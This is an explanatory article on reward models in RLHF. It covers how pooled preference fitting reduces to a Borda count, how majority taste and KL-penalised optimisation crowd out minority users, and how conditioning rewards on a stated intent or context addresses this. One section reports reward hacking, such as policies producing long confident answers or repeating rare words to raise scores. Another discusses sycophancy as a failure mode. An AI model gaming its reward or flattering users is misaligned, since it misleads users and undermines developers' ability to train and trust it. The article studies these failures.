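# Conditioning reward models on stated intent instead of averaging users' preferences

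## What does a reward model do, and where can a user's intent enter it?

A reward model scores responses to a prompt. Developers use its scores to train another model, called the policy, which is the language model that people talk to. They usually fit the reward model to many people's judgements about which of two responses is better, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating example answers and practising on problems with checkable solutions. A reward model that pools everyone's judgements tends to favour what most of those people like. Researchers have tried to avoid this by giving the reward model the user's aim as text, spelling out the aim as a list of criteria, or predicting a spread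 of opinions instead of a single score.

Suppose a high school student asks a chatbot for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The student may be writing for a nutrition class, where the teacher expects sound evidence, or preparing for a national business competition about controversial products. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) includes this case in a dataset of requests whose better answer depends on the circumstances. One candidate essay covers vitamin C, manganese, dietary fibre and the topping's origins in 1960s Canada. The other covers sales, market reach and supply chains. Whichever essay scores higher, the reward is wrong for one of the two purposes, and equal scores don't train the policy to prefer either essay. More data would not help, because scores that depend only on the request and the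 essay cannot rank the two essays in both orders.

The student's request leaves out the intent, which is what the user wants the response to achieve. Pitis and colleagues treat intent as fundamental. In their account, how good a response is depends on the intent behind the prompt, which the prompt only partly specifies. An annotator comparing the two essays therefore has to guess what the student wanted. Context is any added text that narrows the guess, such as a goal, a scenario, a user profile or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot). Context rarely specifies the intent fully. For example, "for a nutrition class" still leaves open how technical the essay should be.

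### The training loop

Developers start with a language model they have already trained on example answers to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons, which record which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. Comparing responses is much easier than writing an ideal one, particularly for qualities like tone. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes a typical record in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that the office might since have changed hands, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

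The next step is to turn these choices into scores. Developers take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number, and write that number as $r(x, y)$, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. It is the standard assumption that the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

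$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If the nutrition essay scores 2 and the business essay scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks the nutrition essay is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks the nutrition essay and 1.31 if the annotator picks the business essay. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss. If 73 out of 100 annotators choose the nutrition essay, the difference settles at about 1, whether the other 27 were careless or had a business competition in mind.

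Now the policy comes in. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this can push the policy into odd corners where the reward model gives high scores for bad reasons, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

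The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows quickly when the policy often produces text that the starting model would almost never write. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a penalty of this kind.

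The exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give, shows how much $\tau$ matters for users with unusual aims. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes only the nutrition essay and the business essay, each half the time. With $\tau = 1$, the trained policy writes the nutrition essay 73% of the time, which matches the split among annotators. With $\tau = 0.25$ it does so 98% of the time, so a moderate majority among annotators decides nearly every response and the business student almost never sees the essay they needed. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, has the same problem because it starts from the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

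### Reward hacking and majority-taste bias

The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for the intended goal. Reward hacking means raising the score while failing to meet that goal or moving away from it. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and of policies that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives them higher scores.

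Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, knowing that a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether the resulting policy will do well or badly.

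The classic measurement of overoptimisation in learned reward models is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large fixed reward model in place of human annotators. As a policy was optimised against smaller models trained on the large model's labels, the large model's score for the policy first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) connects this to the amount of data, with the attainable gain growing roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the permitted KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

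Majority-taste bias, a different failure, is the tendency of a pooled reward to favour what most annotators like, even for users who want something else. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates it with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from wealthier families and would rather read about other things, so the chatbot is trained to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

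Family income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affected people's preferences but isn't given to the reward model as input. They prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, so hidden context affects the scores systematically.

A chatbot that leaves out the Pell Grant, or writes every student a nutrition essay, is doing what the pooled reward favours, without gaming it. Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on whether the goal is average approval, which the chatbot has achieved, or serving each user's intent, for which the pooled reward was a poor proxy from the start. More optimisation against that proxy makes the responses worse for the minority. The remedy also depends on the goal. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more data were harder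 to over-optimise, but a million more comparisons from the same mostly wealthy customers would only estimate the majority's taste more precisely. Liu and colleagues argue that before choosing a method, a developer has to decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust compromise.

### Four forms of reward

The choice shows up in what the reward takes as input and what it gives as output.

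| Form | Written as | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | $r(x, y)$ | Each response gets one score, the same for every user who sends that prompt. |
| Intent-conditioned reward model | $r(x, z, y)$ | The score also depends on a written intent or context $z$, so the two essays can change places when $z$ changes. |
| Rubric | $\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x, y)$ | A judge, usually another language model, grades the response on each written criterion $k$, and the weights $w_k$ set how much each grade counts. |
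| Distributional preference model | $p(s \mid x, y)$ | The model predicts a spread of scores $s$ across people or contexts. |

An intent-conditioned reward model takes the user's intent directly, as text. A rubric expresses intent through its criteria and weights, which a person can read. *RubricBench* (2026) describes the move to rubrics as a reaction against opaque single scores, which can let a policy gain reward through length or a pleasing tone. Criteria can also account for how much of a quality a particular user wants. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the judge grades how close a response comes to the user's preferred level, so a highly technical answer scores low for someone who prefers simple terms. The method then combines the grades using user-specific weights.

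A distributional preference model has no input for the user's intent. Unlike a pooled score, it can represent the annotators' disagreement over the pineapple essays, but it cannot identify which student is asking.

### Taste, error and fact

All of these forms except the pooled one preserve at least some disagreement, which is right only when people differ in taste. People also disagree because someone made a mistake, and they disagree about matters of fact. On matters of fact, the grade should not depend on what the user would like to hear.

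Taste seems to account for much of the disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After excluding pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so, they found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these pairs to identify the causes of disagreement, sometimes finding several for one pair. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and underspecified prompts like the pizza request in about a fifth. Factual errors and other defects in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the readers agreed only moderately about causes. The result for reward models is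 clearer. Standard ones gave the winning response about as large an advantage when annotators were split as when they agreed.

Annotators also answer inconsistently. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites a finding that they did so around 25% of the time across four language tasks. A common way to model this is to multiply the score difference by a reliability factor $\beta$, so that the chance of preferring $y_1$ becomes $\sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$. An annotator with a low $\beta$ chooses almost at random. As long as $\beta$ is positive, unreliability only pulls the probability towards one half, whereas a difference of taste can reverse which response is more likely to be preferred.

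Carelessness and differing intent can look the same in pooled data. If the essays' scores again differ by 1, annotators who all agree on the nutrition essay but are so careless that $\beta = 0.2$ will choose it 55% of the time. A pool of careful annotators, 55% of whom have the nutrition class in mind, produces the same figure. Averaging suits only the careless group, but a developer can't tell from the total which group they have. Asking the same people again would help, since careful annotators should give the same answers. *VariErr NLI* (2024) takes a related approach to judging whether one sentence follows from another, by having annotators explain their labels and then validate them. It also concedes that the field has neither a theory nor a settled procedure for telling error from legitimate variation.

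Questions of fact need separate handling. The South African president does not change with the user's politics, and a user who would rather hear "Zuma" should not get a reward model that prefers it. Letting the user's wishes move that part of the grade would reward sycophancy, which is agreeing with or validating a user when the case calls for correction or disagreement. Accuracy can also shift with a user's identity when nobody asked for it to. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, cite earlier work in which the same language model answered 54% of objective questions correctly for Trump supporters and 62% for Obama supporters. Their own reward keeps the two concerns in separate terms. In simplified form it is

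$$r = r_{\text{truth}}(y, y^*) + \lambda\, r_{\text{pref}}(y, c)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer, the same for everyone, and $c$ describes the style that suits the user's group. A further term penalises gaps in accuracy between groups. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, likewise asks for answers that are both correct and suited to the user.

Adding the terms up does not guarantee that a true answer scores higher than a false one. If a true answer earns 1 point for truth and a false one earns 0, a false answer in the perfect style can outscore a true one in the wrong style when the style weight $\lambda$ is large enough. To prevent this, a developer has to keep $\lambda$ small or give false answers no reward.

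Most requests call for a response that involves both taste and fact. The right material for the pizza essay depends on intent, because one student wants to write about nutrients and the other about sales. But an essay that gives the wrong decade for the invention of Hawaiian pizza should score lower for both students.

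## Why does averaging preferences favour the majority?

When annotators want different things, giving each response a single score settles their disagreement by a particular rule, even if the developer never chose one. Siththaranjan and colleagues identified this rule as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns one point for every rival that voter ranks lower.

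In reward modelling, the candidates are responses to the same prompt and the voters are annotators. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer response $y$ to response $z$. The Borda count of $y$ is the average of that share over the responses that $y$ might face in a comparison:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

A comparison of a response with itself counts as a half. The Borda count is close to 1 for a response that nearly everyone prefers to nearly everything else, and close to 0 for a response that loses almost every comparison. The theorem is that fitting scores with the Bradley–Terry loss gives $r(y) > r(y')$ exactly when $B(y) > B(y')$.

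Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Each response has an observed average win rate, which is its Borda count, and a predicted one, which follows from the scores. The loss is lowest where the two agree for every response:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

The right-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always has a higher score. This holds whatever causes the disagreement, including differences in income, mood or instructions.

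The equation is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that people's preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to hidden context, where that assumption usually fails.

### The college chatbot in numbers

In the Pell Grant example, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of users might have high incomes. They don't say how much each group values each kind of answer, so the utilities below are illustrative.

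| Response | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

On average, the grant information is worth two and a half times as much. But suppose each student simply picks whichever response has the higher utility for them. The other content then wins 80% of the comparisons, and the fitted scores have to satisfy

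$$\sigma(r_{\text{other}} - r_{\text{grant}}) = 0.8$$

The other content therefore scores higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. The scores would be the same if the low-income students' utility were 1,000 instead of 10, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much.

Real annotators are less decisive when two responses seem equally good, so their choices carry some information about preference strength. Suppose each student follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. A high-income student now picks the other content 73% of the time, while a low-income student almost never does. The other content still wins 58% of all comparisons, and its learned reward is 0.34 higher. The grant information would win only if the high-income students' utility difference were below about 0.51 instead of 1. A low-income student's comparison can't count for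 more than one vote, however badly they need the information.

### Borda count is not majority rule

With two responses, the Borda count always favours the one that most annotators prefer. With three or more, it can go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, which can be illustrated with three wedding toasts: a risky joke, a gentle joke and a plain greeting. Everyone who ranks the risky joke first ranks the gentle one second.

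| Toast | Utility | Average utility | Majority contests won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Gentle | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Plain | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

The risky toast beats each of the others by 60% to 40% and has the highest average utility. Yet the rule gives the gentle toast the highest reward, against the preference of a 60% majority, because the gentle toast beats the plain one by 90% to 10%.

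Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over strong support. It tends to favour compromises over polarising responses, and critics have long complained that this gives bland options an advantage. "Majority taste" is therefore a slightly imprecise name for what a pooled reward favours. A minority's favourite response still does badly when most other people dislike it, because it loses most of its comparisons.

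Developers can unintentionally bring the procedure closer to majority rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects first reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to one majority label. Fitting scores to these labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, so the risky toast would come first. For the college chatbot, majority labels would be worse than the raw comparisons because they would turn the 80–20 split into 100–0, and the score gap would grow without limit unless the developer restrained it.

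The Borda theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each response independently of the rest. Real reward models compute every score with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that when scores are a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can score one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. The Borda count is therefore a good guide to what pooled training aims at, but it does not precisely predict what a particular reward model will do.

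### When averaging is harmless

Some disagreement does average out. A person's utility for a response equals the average utility of that response plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one, the fitted scores rank responses by expected utility. They also assume a mild condition that rules out some odd distributions. An annotator who judges essays by their quality, with some random variation from mood, fits this description.

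The college students do not. Their deviations are $-2$ and $+8$ for the grant information, and $+0.2$ and $-0.8$ for the other content. The two sets of deviations are also correlated, because both depend on the student's income.

Survey answers suggest that many real disagreements resemble the students'. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examined 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, a survey that asked people in 75 countries how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49% of respondents, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other given value. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some asked for sources, some for expert opinion and some for unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about how human-like a model should be and whether it should have guardrails. Unlike noise that affects every response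 equally, these differences make particular kinds of response better for some users and worse for others.

The survey does not measure how often such differences change a ranking. Someone who doesn't mention a value in a short answer may still care about it, and the two people who coded the answers agreed only moderately. But many respondents also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, and a comparison between two responses does not record that distinction.

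### What comparisons cannot reveal

In general, no rule can replace the Borda count and reliably find the response with the highest average utility, because comparisons don't contain enough information, however many a developer collects. Suppose the grant information is worth 3 to low-income students instead of 10. Its average utility is now 0.6, below the other content's 0.8, but the comparisons still split 80–20. Any method that relies on these comparisons alone will therefore favour the same response in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result with two populations that also can't be distinguished by their comparisons.

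The problem remains when annotators' answers are noisy. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, consider two annotators who each follow a Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards. For any fitting method, even with perfectly representative data, the learned reward can be arbitrarily far from the average of the two annotators' rewards.

Developers could collect richer data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to people's numerical ratings by least squares would recover average utility, but only if one person's 10 means the same as another's. Halpern and colleagues review proposals that stay closer to comparisons. Under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out which types of people are in the population and how common each type is. One comparison each is too few, because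 a population that doesn't care and a population split between two passionate camps both produce a 50–50 result. The time annotators take to choose can also indicate how strong their preferences are.

Ordinary comparisons also limit what a cleverer rule can achieve. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for annotators whose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and whose choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness parameter $\eta$. A large $\eta$ means that annotators reliably pick the response they like better. In the worst case, a policy that always gives the top-scoring response falls short of the best achievable average utility by a factor of at least roughly $\eta$ and at most a constant times $\eta^2$. With one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee a factor smaller than about $\eta/2$.

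Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. It trains a policy without scores, aiming for one that wins at least half of its pairwise comparisons against any other policy. This would not help the low-income students, though, because when one response wins a majority against every other, the method in its basic form always gives that response. Its guarantee concerns average utility across the population in the worst case, but those students need something that depends on who is asking.

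Even if we could recover the strength of preferences, we would still have to decide how much weight strong preferences deserve. The Borda count compresses extreme utilities because it depends on how each person ranks a response among the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that removing this compression could be dangerous, since it would let people with the most extreme preferences decide. Suppose 2% of users value an abusive answer at 100, everyone else values it at $-1$, and an ordinary answer is worth 0 to all. The abusive answer then wins with an average utility of 1.02.

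Other rules make different trade-offs. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The two have the same average utility, but multiplying people's utilities favours the first. Choosing between these rules is a value judgement that more data can't settle.

### Misreporting and near-duplicates

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying about what they prefer. In the wedding toast example, the 60% of annotators who love the risky toast prefer the gentle one to the plain one, and saying so helps the gentle toast win. Suppose some of them still answer honestly about the risky toast but claim to prefer the plain toast to the gentle one. Once slightly more than a tenth of all annotators do this, the gentle toast's Borda count drops below 0.57 and the risky toast takes first place.

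This trick is useless with only two responses, because the only way to lie is to vote for the response one likes less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors who understand the rule can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive from earlier work on voting and do not measure whether annotators act on it. A paid annotator who sees random pairs probably knows too little to try. An organised group of users rating responses from a product they use every day would have more to gain and a better idea of how to answer.

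The set of responses in the data can change the result even when everyone is honest. Suppose two close paraphrases of the gentle toast are added to the three toasts, and annotators are indifferent between the three gentle versions. The risky toast is now compared with three toasts that it beats by 60% to 40%, as well as with the plain greeting, so its Borda count rises to 0.58. More of each gentle toast's comparisons are ties with its paraphrases, so its count falls to 0.56. The risky toast therefore gets the highest reward, although nobody's opinion has changed.

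Voting theorists call such near-identical candidates clones. Clones are common here because developers usually get candidate responses from language models, which often word the same answer in several ways. Procaccia and colleagues define a fitting method as robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of a response changes the existing scores only slightly and gives the copy nearly the same score as the original. They prove that standard Bradley–Terry fitting is not robust in this sense.

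Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Three paraphrases share the weight of their region, so together they count for roughly as much as one response would. The researchers tested this on answers to a single prompt, with language models in place of human annotators. Adding extra clones to the dataset changed the standard scores much more than the weighted scores.

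The weighting depends on a measure of distance between texts, and two essays can be close by that measure but differ in the one sentence a user needed. The weighting also does not address majority taste. If the only two candidates are the grant information and the other content, reweighting them leaves the 80–20 split unchanged.

### How optimisation shrinks a minority preference

The reward model's scores still reflect the size of the minority, since a score gap of $\ln 4$ corresponds to an 80–20 split. Training the policy can lose this information. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that, with no penalty for straying from the starting model, RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda count. A preference shared by 51% of annotators would then determine every response.

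The usual KL penalty softens this outcome but brings in a bias of its own. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the bias remains even when the reward model is perfect. For two responses, the exact solution given earlier means that the policy's odds of producing $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ are

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times \left(\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

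The first factor comes from the starting model and the second from the annotators. The policy's odds match the annotators' only when the starting model is equally likely to give either response and $\tau = 1$. For the college chatbot, the annotators' odds for grant information are 1 to 4. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time and $\tau = 1$, the trained policy mentions it 20% of the time. If the starting model mentions it only 10% of the time, this drops to 2.7%. A weaker penalty would increase the majority's lead further, as it did with the pizza essays.

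In the extreme form, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the policy almost entirely ignores a minority preference. They looked for the conditions that produce it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses and computed how strongly the starting model favoured one over the other. Its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more evenly spread. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities therefore tends to preserve the starting model's strong preference for one response.

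This evidence is weaker than it may look, because a longer text is nearly always less probable than a shorter one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length differences may explain the extreme probabilities. A model that almost never produces a particular paragraph about the Pell Grant may still mention the grant often in other words. The measurement shows that the starting model strongly influences which text appears, but not that whole viewpoints have disappeared.

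Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the ideal policy matches the reward model's preferences exactly. The pure form of this method made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text, so they applied it only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. On Llama-2-7B, this version reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57. Average response length also grew from 108 to 254, and the text became somewhat less predictable.

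Even perfect matching has limited benefit for a minority, because it preserves their share of the responses without directing those responses to the people who want them. A chatbot that matched the 80–20 split would mention the grant to one student in five, chosen at random. Most low-income students would still not hear about it, and some wealthy students would read about aid they can't get.

### Do reward models do worse where people disagree?

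Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence about trained reward models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for slogans or metaphors. Twenty-five people rated every response from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. They also collected 12,500 judgements comparing pairs of responses. The annotation is far denser than in most preference data, where a response may get only three annotators.

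They then scored the responses with six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and correlated these scores with the average human ratings. The correlation was substantially lower for the responses whose human ratings were most spread out, with cutoffs from the top 2% to the top 16%, than for the full set. The same happened with pairwise comparisons, and with responses that people rated as similar in quality. Language models acting as judges had the same weakness.

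Jiang and colleagues point out that a reward model may score two responses far apart even when their average ratings are similar and different people prefer each one. The policy then learns to produce one and neglect the other, so users with different tastes would all get the same style.

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for a separate claim, that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the evidence for that claim. The original study's main example was a set of metaphors about time that seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 responses shared by the original team and found rivers in 90.2% of them but weaving in only 3.3%, as one of many uncommon images.

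Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the original study's use of a similarity threshold of 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt exceeded it. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. They also rejected the conclusion that only changes to training could restore variety, because rewording the prompts raised measured diversity.

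Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyse only these three claims, which all concern homogeneous output and its remedy. They do not re-examine the human ratings or the reward-model scores. Their criticism is therefore relevant to how often candidate responses will be near-duplicates, but not to the finding about disagreement.

That finding has its own statistical weaknesses. On a five-point scale, responses with widely spread ratings tend to have averages near the middle. When the averages differ little from one another, their correlations with other measures tend to fall, even if the reward model is no worse at judging those responses. Selecting responses of similar quality also narrows the range of averages. The smallest high-disagreement group contains only about 15 of the 750 responses.

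The comparison with average ratings also can't show whose taste the reward models favour. The correlation could be low because the models follow the majority, follow a smaller group, or reward a feature, such as length, that no group cares about. Telling these explanations apart would require both model scores and ratings from identifiable groups for the same responses.

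## How does a reward model conditioned on intent work?

An intent-conditioned reward model takes a description of what the user wants as an input, so it can rank the two pizza essays differently for the nutrition student and the business student. This works only if the description is detailed enough and the model's scores depend on it.

Pitis and colleagues express the dependence on intent in a small formal model. Utility belongs to an intent $i$ and a response $y$, written $u(i, y)$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds within a single intent:

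$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid i) = \sigma\big(u(i,y_1) - u(i,y_2)\big)$$

Users can write the same prompt $x$ with different intents, and $p(i \mid x)$ is the probability of intent $i$ given that prompt. Pitis and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed on only about 65% of comparisons. They say one way to understand this disagreement is that annotators guess different intents.

A context $z$ picks out a group of intents, such as all those of students writing for a nutrition class. If we know how useful a response is in each context, its utility given the prompt alone is the average

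$$u(x,y) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, u\big((x,z),y\big)$$

This is average utility, whereas ordinary training produces a Borda count. Pitis and colleagues use average utility as their ideal, but note that a developer with separate scores for each context can combine them by another rule.

### Two sources of error

Suppose a reward model has to compare two responses without knowing the context. Write $\Delta_z$ for the true difference in utility between them in context $z$, $p_z$ for the true probability of that context, and put hats on the model's estimates. The true and estimated gaps are

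$$\Delta = \sum_z p_z \Delta_z, \qquad \hat\Delta = \sum_z \hat p_z \hat\Delta_z$$

Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting $\sum_z p_z \hat\Delta_z$, gives

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z\big(p_z - \hat p_z\big)$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\big|\Delta - \hat\Delta\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_z p_z\big|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big|}_{\text{preference error}} + \underbrace{\sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p_z - \hat p_z\big|}_{\text{context error}}$$

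The preference error comes from misjudging which response is better in a given context, and by how much. Misidentifying the context causes the context error, which matters most when the model predicts that one response is much better than the other.

Here is an illustration with the pizza essays, where a positive gap favours the nutrition essay.

| Context | True probability | Estimated probability | True gap | Estimated gap |
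|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition class | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Business competition | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3 | −2.5 |

The true gap is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 3 = 0.5$, so the nutrition essay is better on average. The estimate is $0.5 \times 1.5 - 0.5 \times 2.5 = -0.5$, which puts the business essay first. The error is 1.0. The bound is 1.3, the sum of 0.5 in preference error and 0.8 in context error. The error is smaller than the bound because the model underestimates the strength of preference in both contexts, and these two mistakes partly cancel.

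Correcting only the probabilities would change the estimate to 0.3 and restore the right order. Correcting only the gaps would leave it at −0.5. The flip therefore comes from the guess about context, which the student could correct by stating the purpose in a few words. Once the purpose is known, the model's estimates of 1.5 and −2.5 rank the essays correctly for either student. Even a perfect average, with a gap of 0.5, would put the nutrition essay first for both students, which is wrong for one of them.

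A confident wrong guess about intent produces a larger error than hedging between contexts. If the student is writing for the nutrition class but the model confidently infers the business competition, it estimates a gap of −2.5 when the true gap is 2, an error of 4.5. Weighting the contexts equally would give an error of 2.5.

The bound holds however finely a developer divides up the intents. With no context, all of the error is preference error. At the other extreme, the context could specify the preferred response. The reward model would then have nothing left to judge, but finding the right context would be as hard as writing the right answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They also suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than plausible responses. If so, annotators' time could be better spent describing the context than making more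 comparisons.

The algebra shows that knowing the context helps only to the extent that the model judges well within that context, which researchers can test. It can't confirm either idea, because it doesn't show how large the two errors are in a real reward model. An ordinary reward model also has no explicit probabilities for contexts, so the analysis has to assume them.

### Data in which the preference reverses

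A dataset can include written criteria without testing whether a model uses them. In Preference Bench, an earlier dataset of this kind, one response was usually better regardless of the criteria, so GPT-4 Turbo picked the labelled winner almost as often without them (85.4%) as with them (86.0%).

Pitis and colleagues therefore built a dataset around value judgements that a change of circumstances could overturn, which the economist Amartya Sen called non-basic. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 records, each with a prompt, a context and a preference between two responses. The records come in pairs that share the same prompt and responses, but their contexts favour opposite responses. The pineapple essays are one such pair.

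A model that ignores the context gets one record right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Length, polish and general quality can't help, because they are identical in both records. The same holds during training. If the model gives the two responses a score difference of $d$ regardless of context, its average loss on the pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(d) + \ln \sigma(-d)\big]$$

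This loss is smallest at $d = 0$, where it equals 0.69, the same as giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. The model can only get a lower loss by using the context.

The contexts come in two forms. A criterion is a short sentence about which features matter, such as a formal tone that emphasises the technical side of C++. A scenario describes the situation behind the request, from which the model must infer what kind of response would suit. In a blind check of 100 records of each form, human choices matched the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. Agreement was high partly because Pitis and colleagues avoided ambiguous cases, which also made the right choice rather easy once the context was known.

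They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model, built on the open model Mistral, on about 34,000 records from this dataset and a general preference dataset. The test prompts were not in the training data.

| Model | No context | With criteria | With scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model before fine-tuning | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
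| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Without context, every model performs at chance, as the pairs are designed to ensure. With context, even the reward model that had no special training does much better than chance, particularly when the context is phrased as a criterion. Fine-tuning helps most when the context is a scenario.

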